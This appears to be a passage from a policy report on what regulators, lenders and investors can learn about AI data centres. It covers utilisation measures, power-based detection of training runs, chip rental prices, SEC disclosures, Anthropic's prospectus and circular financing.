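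Usable form matters because officials sometimes misread documents. If the regulator's staff misread a quarter of contracts, the contract's effective accuracy drops from 80% to 65% and its value as evidence drops from $88 million to $19 million. If they misread a third, its value is zero, and staff who still acted on their reading would do $4 million worse than if they had not looked at the contract.

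Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, explain why a good summary can help even though it contains nothing new. They study explanations of AI predictions, which a computer derives from data the user already has. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from such an explanation, so anyone who offers one is assuming that people miss something in the raw data. It takes an experiment to find out whether the explanation helps. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve people's decisions. They therefore distinguish between the value an ideal user could get from an explanation and the improvement real users achieve.

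In a blog post, Jessica Hullman lists four places where the difference can arise. People may start from the wrong probabilities, fail to take in what a display contains, adjust their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. A one-page summary of a contract's termination clauses would help staff take in its contents, but it would do little for a regulator who started with an unrealistic view of how often planned data centres get built.

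The recipient must also have a choice. If the law requires the regulator to approve every application that meets technical standards, approval is the only action available. Both terms in the formula then equal $100 million, and even perfect information is worth nothing to the regulator. The same record might still be valuable to a legislature that could change the law, or to a utility that could ask the developer for a deposit.

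### Public or secret, usable or unusable

None of the five conditions requires the information to be public or secret. In 2017, for example, Amsterdam began collecting data from Airbnb's public website, partly to check whether landlords were following its rules on short-term lets, as Rieder and Hofmann report. The listings bore directly on whether a landlord had broken a rule, they were current, and the city could analyse them. The main weakness was supply, because a website can block automated collection. A company can also demand that collection stop, as Facebook did when researchers at New York University used a tool that collected its political advertisements from volunteers' browsers.

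The regional average in the worked example is public but unusable for approving a single connection, though it might be very useful to an official planning a power station for the whole region. Rieder and Hofmann give a different kind of example, a German media law that requires platforms to publish their main criteria for ranking content. The criteria have to be easy to find and understand, but they are far simpler than the systems they describe. A regulator could read all of them and still be unable to predict how a platform would treat a particular post.

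A confidential contract is usable if it reaches the regulator before the vote, the staff can interpret it, and the law allows the regulator to refuse approval. Lenders already rely on secret documents in this way. A bank deciding whether to lend against CoreWeave's contract with Meta can ask to read the contract, employ lawyers who understand it, and decline the loan or charge more interest. The bank can make a better decision without the public seeing the contract. A utility regulator has just as strong a reason to see such contracts, but it may lack the bank's leverage over a developer, who has to satisfy the lender to get a loan.

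Finally, a record can be secret and unusable even after it reaches an official. Some authorities have held data they could not use. Suppose a cloud provider sends the regulator a year of raw usage logs two months after the vote. The logs are genuine and detailed, but the decision has already been made, nobody on the staff can process them, and they describe existing sites when the regulator wanted to know about a planned one. Secrecy did not cause these problems, so publishing the logs would not help this regulator, although an outside engineer might be able to analyse them for a later decision.

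### Information with no use yet

That engineer points to a serious objection. Information that is useless today may matter later or to somebody else. A rule that officials may collect only what a current decision requires could stop them from discovering new problems, because no pending decision will concern a harm that nobody has thought to measure. Rieder and Hofmann observe that platforms refuse to release the data needed for independent research and then cite the lack of research as evidence that they do no harm. AI infrastructure companies could do the same.

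The value-of-information formula can account for much of this. A record's total value is the sum of its value in each decision it might affect, weighted by the chance that the decision arises, minus the cost of keeping the record. The published average is worth nothing for the current application. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will face an otherwise identical application next year with a starting probability of 60%, the average is worth $2.4 million now, before storage costs. The probabilities are guesses, but without them the objection would justify collecting everything forever, since almost any record might be useful to someone.

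An authority can also choose records sensibly without knowing what it will later need to decide. Guo and colleagues draw on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Under this theorem, if someone can produce signal B from signal A alone, by summarising it or adding random errors, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision, provided the person deciding can use both properly. For example, anyone with hourly meter readings for each data centre can calculate the regional average, but nobody can recover the readings from the average. An authority unsure of its future needs should therefore keep the detailed readings. It should also give priority to records that would otherwise disappear. A lease will probably still exist in five years, whereas a company may delete its usage logs within months.

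Keeping a record is different from publishing it. Rieder and Hofmann, who favour broad access, accept that some data should go only to certain groups, or stay on the company's servers while outsiders run approved analyses there. It is harder to serve users nobody has thought of, because they cannot request a record without knowing that it exists. An authority could reduce that problem by publishing a list of the records it holds, with their dates and coverage, while keeping the contents confidential.

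Voters and journalists would still lose out, because a calculation of what the contract is worth to the regulator leaves out their interest. They may want to judge whether the regulator itself decided well when deciding whom to trust or elect, and a list of confidential files will not be enough for that.

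## Utilisation: how much of the installed computing capacity is in use

Utilisation is the share of installed computing capacity in use. A company can calculate it from the number of chips that have power, are rented to customers or are running a program, from the amount of useful calculation the running chips perform, or from the electricity the site draws. The highest result can be several times the lowest, so an authority has to specify which measure it wants.

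### Five measures of one cluster

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips. At a typical moment, 9,500 have power and the rest need repair. Customers have rented 9,000, but only 5,000 of those are running a program. These do useful work at 36% of their top speed, which equals the full output of 1,800 chips. The operator has contracted with its utility for up to 16 megawatts, and the site draws 9.6.

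| Measure | Calculation | Result | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips powered on | 9,500 / 10,000 | 95% | Data-centre operator, cloud provider |
| Chips rented | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% | Cloud provider; each customer for its own share |
| Chips busy | 5,000 / 10,000 | 50% | Customer; cloud provider if it collects readings from the chips |
| Useful calculation | 1,800 / 10,000 | 18% | AI developer; cloud provider can estimate it |
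| Power drawn | 9.6 / 16 megawatts | 60% | Utility, data-centre operator |

All five results are correct. A bank that has lent against the rent mostly needs the 90% figure, and a grid planner needs the 60% figure. A legislature deciding whether to subsidise more machines should look first at the 50% figure. Results also depend on which chips are counted. An AI developer could truthfully report 36% by counting only the chips running its jobs, but the figure for the same work is 20% if all the rented chips are counted.

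The standard monitoring tool for Nvidia's AI chips, called GPUs, counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if most of it is idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) notes that one common GPU has 108 processing units, and that a job using only one of them can still register as 100%. The study instead measured the share of units at work, ten times a second.

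A chip can also use more or less of its memory than of its processing capacity. *Harvest* (2026) cites industry figures, including average memory use of about 43% in one large cloud provider's inference cluster and 42% at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In Kalos, a cluster for developing language models, half the chips used more than 75% of their memory. A chip with full memory may have no room for a second program, even when its processors are doing little.

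Useful calculation is the most demanding measure. Engineers call it model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

MFU = operations per second that the model needs / (number of chips × top operations per second of each chip)

No cluster gets close to 100% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia give 35 to 50% as the healthy range for training. An official who took an MFU of 36% to mean that 64% of the machine was wasted would badly underrate a well-run cluster.

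### What cloud providers already record

In 2024 Heim and colleagues used conversations with cloud providers and the providers' privacy policies to describe which records the providers kept. The records relevant to utilisation fall into four groups.

| Record | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Chips rented |
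| Whole cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Power drawn, whether machines are working together |
| Individual machine | Activity of chip cores, memory traffic | Some did | Chips busy |
| Customer's program | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | What the calculation is for |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, but they only give an upper limit on how much the customer computed, which is the number of chips multiplied by hours and top speed. Estimating the actual amount also requires the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes an MFU between 15 and 35% for the main training of several Chinese models. A given training run costs 2.3 times as much at 15% as at 35%.

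Since 2024 it has become easier to replace the guess with a measurement. Nvidia's chips contain counters that record their own activity, and Pedersen and colleagues turned two of them into an estimate of MFU:

estimate = share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Matrix circuits do nearly all the arithmetic in AI models. If they are active in 40% of cycles and the chip runs at 90% of its maximum speed, the estimated utilisation is 36%. A cloud provider can calculate this for every job without touching the customer's code or asking the customer for help.

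Nvidia needed the estimate because its engineers could not see how fully their clusters were being used. Each team had to add code to report its MFU, and only about 20% of workloads had that code. Some of the reports were also wrong. One job on 288 chips reported 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the company, but the counters showed 26% because the team's software had used a formula that didn't fit the model's design. The error seems to have been unintentional, so an authority that relies on developers' self-reports could be misled even when the developers are honest.

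In controlled tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding in the calculations. Agreement was weaker across 608 real training jobs, where the correlation between the counters and the reported MFU was 0.78, partly because of errors in the reports. The counters also count useful and pointless arithmetic alike, so they would not reveal that a company was running needless jobs to look busy.

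Detecting determined cheating would require new instruments. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records and basic power monitoring as usable now, but notes that chip makers designed the existing counters for debugging and that anyone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. A sealed meter on the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. This delay is a serious obstacle for an arms-control treaty but matters less for a subsidy, where an authority could detect most crudely invented figures by comparing ordinary counter readings with bills and electricity use.

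Providers can now measure much more than they could in 2024, but the United States has dropped its main rule for reporting any of it to the government. In January 2025, the federal government revoked an executive order that had required companies to report their very large computing clusters.

### What outsiders can infer from power

Utilities already meter electricity use, and customers cannot easily hide it, but it is a poor guide to how many chips are busy because idle chips draw power too. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings from 756 chips in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. One type of chip drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, and about 35 watts once the program had closed.

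The cluster used 41.6% of the energy it would have used at its rated maximum. During jobs of two hours or more, the chips were active for 61% of the time, had an idle program loaded for 15%, and had no program loaded for 24%. The energy figure also covers shorter jobs and unallocated chips, so it isn't directly comparable with these percentages, but anyone who took 41.6% as the share of chips that were active could easily be very wrong. The size of the error also varies with the type of work. When Lei and colleagues replayed traffic patterns from commercial AI services on their own machines, chips with an idle program loaded accounted for between 7% and 65% of the energy.

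The hypothetical cluster shows how sensitive such estimates are to assumptions about idle power. Suppose a busy chip there draws 1.2 kilowatts and an idle one 0.4. The 9,500 powered chips draw 7.8 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment take the remaining 1.8. An outsider who knew all these figures could calculate that 5,000 chips were busy. If the outsider wrongly assumed that idle chips drew 0.6 kilowatts, the same calculation would give 3,500 busy chips, or 35% utilisation instead of 50%.

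Some of the power that busy chips draw is also wasted. Nvidia says that as little as 60% of the power does AI work and that 10% is lost to failures and restarts (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). Nvidia sells much of the equipment that might reduce this waste, so it has a reason to draw attention to it.

Power readings may be better at revealing what kind of work is going on. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause to exchange results roughly once a second, so the site's power rises and falls rhythmically. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often a power-based detector would raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this in October, using simulated data.

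The study simulated five-minute power readings for a data centre in which one job took 90% of the computing power. That job was training in some simulations and inference in others, and several small training jobs always ran in the background. The rhythm of power use in real training drifts as machines slow down or overheat, so the detector tracks the drift using a method borrowed from sonar. It caught at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the inference cases. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 59% after a slight drift.

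The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, it found only a third of training runs. A utility's hourly totals would therefore be useless for detecting them, but a suitable meter could be fitted outside the operator's control.

A 1% error rate would also give an innocent site about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one site in a thousand. They then tested the method against operators who tried to hide. The most effective tactic, varying the amount of work between pauses, concealed 73% of five-minute periods, but the daily test still caught 87% of those runs. In a small experiment, training in this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

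These results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their model of inference power, and they have not checked it against measurements. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could have a similar rhythm to training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and companies may install them anyway to protect the grid. Even a perfect detector would show a legislature only that a big training run was under way, not how many of the chips were taking part or how well they were working.

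### How much capacity is idle

The developers of the largest models rarely publish their utilisation. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, had an MFU of about 11%, according to someone who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. The researcher had an obvious interest in criticising a competitor. The memo is better evidence because xAI did not write it for the public, though it covers only a few weeks.

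Nvidia's review of its own large clusters found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks, roughly half of what it considers healthy. A low figure helps to justify the new efficiency measure Nvidia was promoting. But the figure is also unflattering to Nvidia, and the company's engineers had direct access to the machines, so it is probably the most trustworthy number from industry.

Universities publish far more. Sheinberg and colleagues studied 319 chips at Princeton for ten days in autumn 2024 and found that the cluster used 29% of its processing capacity. Half of the jobs averaged below 5%. The typical user still waited nearly two hours for one chip and two days for several, because each job got exclusive use of its chips, however little it used them. In *DeepShare* (2026), Lei and colleagues report 19.8% over a week on 219 chips at another university, and cite studies of commercial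 clusters that found between 25 and 52%. Both teams want to improve chip-scheduling software, so low figures help their case, but they describe their methods in enough detail for others to check. University clusters run many short experiments and are not a good sample of the industry, as Lei and colleagues say of their own.

The most dramatic figure comes from Cast AI, which reported in 2026 that average GPU utilisation was 5% across tens of thousands of clusters that use Kubernetes, a common system for assigning programs to machines. Cloud Native Now's *Utilization of Kubernetes Infrastructure Remains Abysmal* dates the data to 2025. Cast AI sells software that it says reduces this waste, and it counted only clusters that had not been optimised. The figure may be accurate for those clusters, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a site like Abilene.

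In a survey of businesses by the technology news site VentureBeat, 79% of respondents said their chips were idle at least half the time, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026). The survey drew 385 respondents over three months, all from organisations with at least 100 employees or consultants answering for a client. The article equates being idle at least half the time with average utilisation of 50% or less, but a chip that runs all day at 40% of capacity has low utilisation and is never idle. It isn't clear which measure the respondents had in mind, or whether they had looked at any logs.

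Together these figures make it likely that universities and ordinary businesses leave a lot of computing capacity unused. The evidence is much weaker for the largest data centres, where the only public sources are one leaked memo and one supplier's review of itself. A legislature considering a subsidy for such a site would have to ask for its logs to find out how much of its capacity is in use.

Idle capacity isn't always available to others. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a study of clusters run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Many chips were idle, but they were often scattered across machines, lacked matching processors or were reserved by users. A scheme to lend idle hours to universities could rely on only some of those hours.

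### When a customer rents chips and leaves them idle

Suppose one customer rents all 10,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster and keeps them switched on, but uses only 1,000 and holds the rest for fear of not being able to get them later. The share of chips rented is 100%, so the cluster looks full to the landlord, the bank and the cloud provider. The customer's MFU could still be a respectable 36%, because developers normally calculate it only for jobs that are running. Power draw is only weak evidence of the idle chips. At the rates assumed earlier, the 10,000 chips would draw 4.8 megawatts, or 40% of what they would draw if all were busy.

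Only the share of rented chips that are busy, which is 10%, shows the problem. The customer can calculate this share from its job records, and the cloud provider can if it collects readings from individual machines. Neither has much reason to volunteer it, because the provider gets paid whether or not the chips are busy, and the customer would be admitting that it had kept scarce equipment from its competitors.

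There is some evidence that users hoard computing capacity. Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* blames a "hoarding instinct" for part of the waste it found, and argues that hoarding worsens the shortage and raises prices. VentureBeat's survey has led to a similar explanation, that companies bought chips in a panic during the shortage and then lacked the projects or staff to use them. In the university cluster that *DeepShare* examined, groups of users claimed their whole monthly quota in bursts and then left the chips idle. At Princeton, however, completely idle chips accounted for less than 3% of reserved time, and most of the waste came from jobs that used a small part of a chip. But Princeton's reservations expire, whereas a commercial customer may have a contract for years.

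Another company can also take over surplus capacity. Elon Musk's companies handed Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, to their rival Anthropic. Tom's Hardware suggests that the site may have had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot Grok needed, and that its mixture of chips made it unsuitable for training. While xAI used the site itself, there was no rental figure. Once Anthropic took it over, the rental figure would have been 100% from the first day, whether or not Anthropic had started using the chips.

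A low busy share does not prove hoarding. A company that answers users' questions may need twice as many chips in the evening as at night, and a sensible company keeps some in reserve for failures. An authority could distinguish such uses from hoarding by asking for the hourly busy share over several months. Chips reserved for busy periods would be used from time to time, whereas hoarded chips would stay idle even at the daily peak. A customer waiting to begin a large training run would look like a hoarder until the run started, so the authority would also need to see the customer's plans, which the cloud provider doesn't have.

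## Prices, contracts and financing

A customer that rents chips must pay for them even when they sit idle. Outsiders often find it harder to learn how much the customer pays than how heavily it uses the chips, because an hour on the same chip can have several prices at once and the prices in the largest deals are private.

### Several prices for the same hour

A cloud provider publishes a list price available to any customer. A large customer negotiates a contract price, usually by committing to rent for years. The spot price is the price of renting a chip immediately for a short time, and it moves with supply and demand. A company that runs its own data centres may set an internal transfer price that its cloud division charges its AI division. Some start-ups pay in cloud credits, which are vouchers that a provider gives away as a promotion or exchanges for shares.

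The figures below are invented, but they show how the prices of one chip could differ.

| Kind of price | Price per chip-hour | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| List | $6.00 | Everyone |
| Spot | $2.80 | Anyone who asks for a quote that day |
| Three-year contract | $2.10 | Buyer, seller, probably their lenders |
| Internal transfer | $1.50 | The company's own accountants |
| Cloud credits | $6.00 in credits | Provider and start-up |

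The list price is a poor guide to what large buyers pay, because providers give them discounts in return for commitments that small buyers can't make. A customer that commits to 100,000 chips for three years removes the risk that the chips will sit idle, and the contract may help the provider borrow the money to buy them. The provider can later change the discount without changing the list price, so even the trend in list prices may not match the trend in what large buyers pay.

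Credits make computing look more expensive than it is. Suppose a start-up gives a provider shares in exchange for $10 million of credits and spends them at the list price. It gets 1.67 million chip-hours, which would have cost $3.5 million under the three-year contract. Taking the credits at face value therefore makes the provider's payment for the shares look nearly three times as large as it does at the contract price.

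A contract price also differs from the cost of each hour the customer uses. Many large contracts are "take or pay", meaning that the customer owes the full amount whether or not it uses the chips. If the chips are in use half the time, a price of $2.10 per rented hour works out to $4.20 per hour of use.

When a contract does become public, outsiders often learn the total price but not how much computing it buys. SiliconANGLE reported from SpaceX's share-offering documents that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If the money bought only the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, the price would be about $7.80 per chip-hour. But Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the agreement covers two sites, and if it bought all of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips, the price would be about $3.40. The size of the commitment was also uncertain. Three years of payments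 come to $45 billion, but either side could cancel on ninety days' notice, which would have left Anthropic owing less than $4 billion.

### Rental indices and futures

A chip-rental index is meant to turn scattered deals into one public price. The compiler picks a standard product, such as an hour on a particular Nvidia chip, and collects advertised prices or completed rentals from cloud providers and online marketplaces. It then adjusts for differences such as location and length of rental, discards extreme values, and takes a median or a weighted average. Advertised prices are easy to collect, but customers may not be paying them. Completed rentals are better evidence, but firms must be willing to report them.

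An index built this way misses most of the computing that large AI developers buy. Their contracts are private, and the terms are so specific that the compiler could hardly convert them to the standard product even with a copy. Computing that a company supplies to itself has no market price. Deals in which the supplier also lends to the customer or owns part of it are also hard to include, because the customer may accept a higher rent in exchange for a cheaper loan.

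Suppose 95% of chip-hours go to customers with contracts at $2.10 and the other 5% sell at the spot price of $2.80. The average price is about $2.14, but the index, which tracks only the spot price, is $2.80. If the spot price then halves, the index also halves, while the average falls by only about 3%. A central bank that read the index as a measure of the industry's income would be alarmed needlessly. The index would be very useful to a bank that had lent against the chips, because it estimates what the chips would earn if the contract customers left.

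A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. One based on a rental index would normally settle in cash, with the losing side paying the difference between the agreed price and the index. A provider planning to rent out a million chip-hours at next summer's spot price could sell futures at $2.80 an hour. If the index fell to $2.00, the provider would receive $800,000 to make up for the lower rents. If its chips were older than the standard ones and their rent fell by $1.20, the provider would still receive only 80 cents an hour.

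The price of a future on a chip rental index is a public forecast by people with money at stake. Because they are forecasting the index, their forecast has the same gaps. If only a few rentals determine the index, a trader with a large position in futures might also be able to move it by renting some chips at an unusually high or low price.

### What listed companies have to publish

Investors in a listed company are entitled to more information than an index provides. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes the American disclosure rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. A listed company must publish annual (Form 10-K) and quarterly (Form 10-Q) reports, and must announce certain important events on Form 8-K within four business days.

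Much of this depends on whether a fact is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. Materiality therefore depends on the company. A $1 billion lease could be the most important fact about a small landlord but too minor for its hyperscaler tenant to mention. Because the rule is meant for investors, the tenant may not have to disclose the lease even if a utility regulator needs to know about it.

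When a company files a material contract, it may redact terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. These often include the unit price, which is among the figures an official most wants. The terms of a private loan, including its covenants, may be known only to the borrower and its lenders.

Companies can also place a data centre in a separate financing vehicle, a company that exists only to own the asset and owe the debt. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint venture that Meta and Blue Owl formed in 2025 to build a two-gigawatt site in Louisiana. A vehicle that Blue Owl created borrowed more than $27 billion. Meta took a four-year lease that it can renew every four years, and guaranteed that the site would keep a certain value. This kept the asset off Meta's balance sheet, although the lenders relied heavily on Meta's promises.

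Private companies don't have to file these reports. Until 2012, an American company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress then raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Strauss and colleagues point out that employees paid in shares no longer count, and that a vehicle that pools many investors' money counts as one shareholder. OpenAI has used these rules to raise very large sums without publishing accounts.

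### What companies tell investors about AI

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They sorted the filings by legal category and had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, label the tone of the 7,440 with enough text. It labelled 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Most filings were about business deals or financial results, and companies rarely mentioned safety problems. Many filings used a voluntary catch-all category, which may mean companies didn't know where AI news belonged.

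The largest spenders made few of the filings. Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. The average company in the sample made between four and five, so Amazon made about three times as many as a typical company while spending far more on AI. This is to be expected under the materiality rule, which requires Amazon to announce a contract only if it is huge.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies avoid negative news, but their count can't establish that. It covers only events that companies announced, and nobody knows how many bad ones they left out. Signing a large contract is also one of the main reasons for filing a Form 8-K, so it might be normal for most filings to be positive. A comparison with filings on other subjects would have tested this. The study also reports no check of the labels by human readers, and it covers AI in general, not just computing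 contracts. It is decent evidence that an official could not learn much about AI infrastructure from these filings, but weaker evidence that companies are hiding bad news.

One proposal would add a standing section on AI to annual reports, including a company's dependence on a single cloud provider. This disclosure would help investors, and perhaps competition authorities, but would not reveal what the company pays per chip-hour.

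### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, which is far more detailed than an ordinary announcement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was published on 26 October, before its share offering in November. It gives readers a rare chance to compare a company's account of its contracts with months of earlier guesswork about them.

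Anthropic had described its computing mostly in units of power. In its May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but gave no prices. It had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. In July, Cape Fear Advisors pieced together other deals from the filings of Anthropic's partners, including a twenty-year lease on a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky. Details of one vehicle that bought Google chips and leased them to Anthropic were spread across four companies' filings. In June, *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, had to rely on press reports for the vehicle's debts and could not confirm that the deal had closed.

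Journalists at The Information had nevertheless got close to the total before the prospectus appeared (*How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*). In Fortune, Forlini (2026) then found commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion in the prospectus (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). On the same day, also in Fortune, Kahn (2026) put them at up to $750 billion with chip leases included (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The two articles probably differ over which leases and future options to count, so even a public document of more than 300 pages didn't settle the total.

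The prospectus added much more about how binding the commitments were. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum payments from an amended version: about $45 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121 billion to Google. Anthropic owes these sums even if it doesn't use the computing capacity, but payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June 2026. A lender needs to know both the minimum payments and the guaranteed revenue, and the May announcement disclosed neither.

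Some obligations were much larger than earlier documents suggested. Deals with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year but had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. Capital spending figures therefore left out nearly all of the company's commitments.

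The prospectus also provides evidence about utilisation. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimated that less than a third went on serving customers. An outsider could not have worked out that split in dollars from power measurements.

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with the prospectus, including several of the contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each pod (a group of chips installed together), the revenue targets it must meet to unlock Google's funding, and the amount of capacity that unlocks Amazon's funding. A competition authority could therefore learn from the exhibits that Google's funding was conditional, but not how hard the conditions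 were to meet.

The suppliers' own filings fill only some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the amended prospectus with everything the partners had filed with the SEC in 2026 and counted 18 relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in four, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which announced the deal on Form 8-K, but the prospectus does not mention Akamai. The sum is about 2% of the total that Forlini reports, so Anthropic may have considered it too small to name.

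OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has no public filing. AIStockWire (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, credits OpenAI with $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts and Anthropic with $671.5 billion, counting maximum amounts. It classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable, though Anthropic can leave some of those deals if the supplier breaches the contract. It found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. The exact totals deserve some caution because they are a news site's tally, but the difference in what is disclosed about the two companies' contracts is clear enough. A share offering can require a company to disclose a great deal of information, but the company decides when to hold one.

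### Circular financing

The suppliers in Anthropic's prospectus are also its investors and lenders. In circular financing, a supplier provides money that its customer then spends, directly or through another company, on the supplier's products. These sales can look like evidence of outside demand even though the supplier funded part of that demand.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer. The developer earns another $2 billion from its customers and spends all $12 billion renting computing power from a cloud provider. The cloud provider spends $9 billion of that on chips.

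| Company | Cash in | Cash out | Change in cash | Revenue it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $9bn from chips | $10bn for shares | −$1bn | $9bn |
| Cloud provider | $12bn from rent | $9bn for chips | +$3bn | $12bn |
| AI developer | $10bn for shares, $2bn from customers | $12bn for rent | $0 | $2bn |
| All three | | | +$2bn | $23bn |

The companies honestly report $23 billion of revenue between them, and the chips exist, but only $2 billion came from outside the group. If the developer's customers are spending $12 billion a year by the time the chip maker's investment runs out, the investment will have supported the developer until it could pay its rent from revenue. If they are still spending $2 billion, the developer can pay only a sixth of its rent, and the cloud provider has little reason to buy more chips. The chip maker would then lose sales at the same time as its shares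 in the developer lost value.

*Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) compares such arrangements with deals from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies bought capacity on each other's networks. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the SEC alleged that it had not told investors how far its results depended on these reciprocal deals. The company settled a class action for $325 million. AI deals can be harder to follow because they often involve three or more companies, any of which may be private.

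Connor and colleagues are also wary of backlog, the future revenue a company expects from contracts it has signed. AIStockWire's tally lists about $300 billion in contracts for Oracle, all with OpenAI. Oracle's accounts show a large backlog but not whether OpenAI will have the money to pay. Investors have already sued Oracle twice over its AI disclosures. One suit alleges that Oracle did not adequately warn them how much debt it would need, and the other also raises its reliance on OpenAI.

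Under its agreement with Anthropic, Broadcom lends money instead of buying shares. KSL published the Reuters report, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, on 1 October, and the terms appeared later in the exhibits. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom both supplies the chips and bears the risk that Anthropic won't pay for them. According to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

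A supplier that owns part of its customer can also report a profit when the customer's value rises. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found a $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes. Different accounting rules or assumptions may explain the difference, but it shows how much an official's estimate of risk can depend on which company's accounts they read.

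### The Bank of England's warning

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England concluded that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. That figure leaves out bonds from chip makers and data-centre operators.

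Hyperscalers' bonds are easier to count than their other obligations. The Bank of England also estimated their total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is not a forecast of losses, because a guarantor pays only if somebody else fails to, and a lease gives the tenant a building to use. The estimate is a far better starting point than bonds alone for a supervisor who wants to know what hyperscalers might have to pay in a crisis, but it doesn't identify the lenders that would suffer if the hyperscalers couldn't pay.

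### What lenders and regulators can each see

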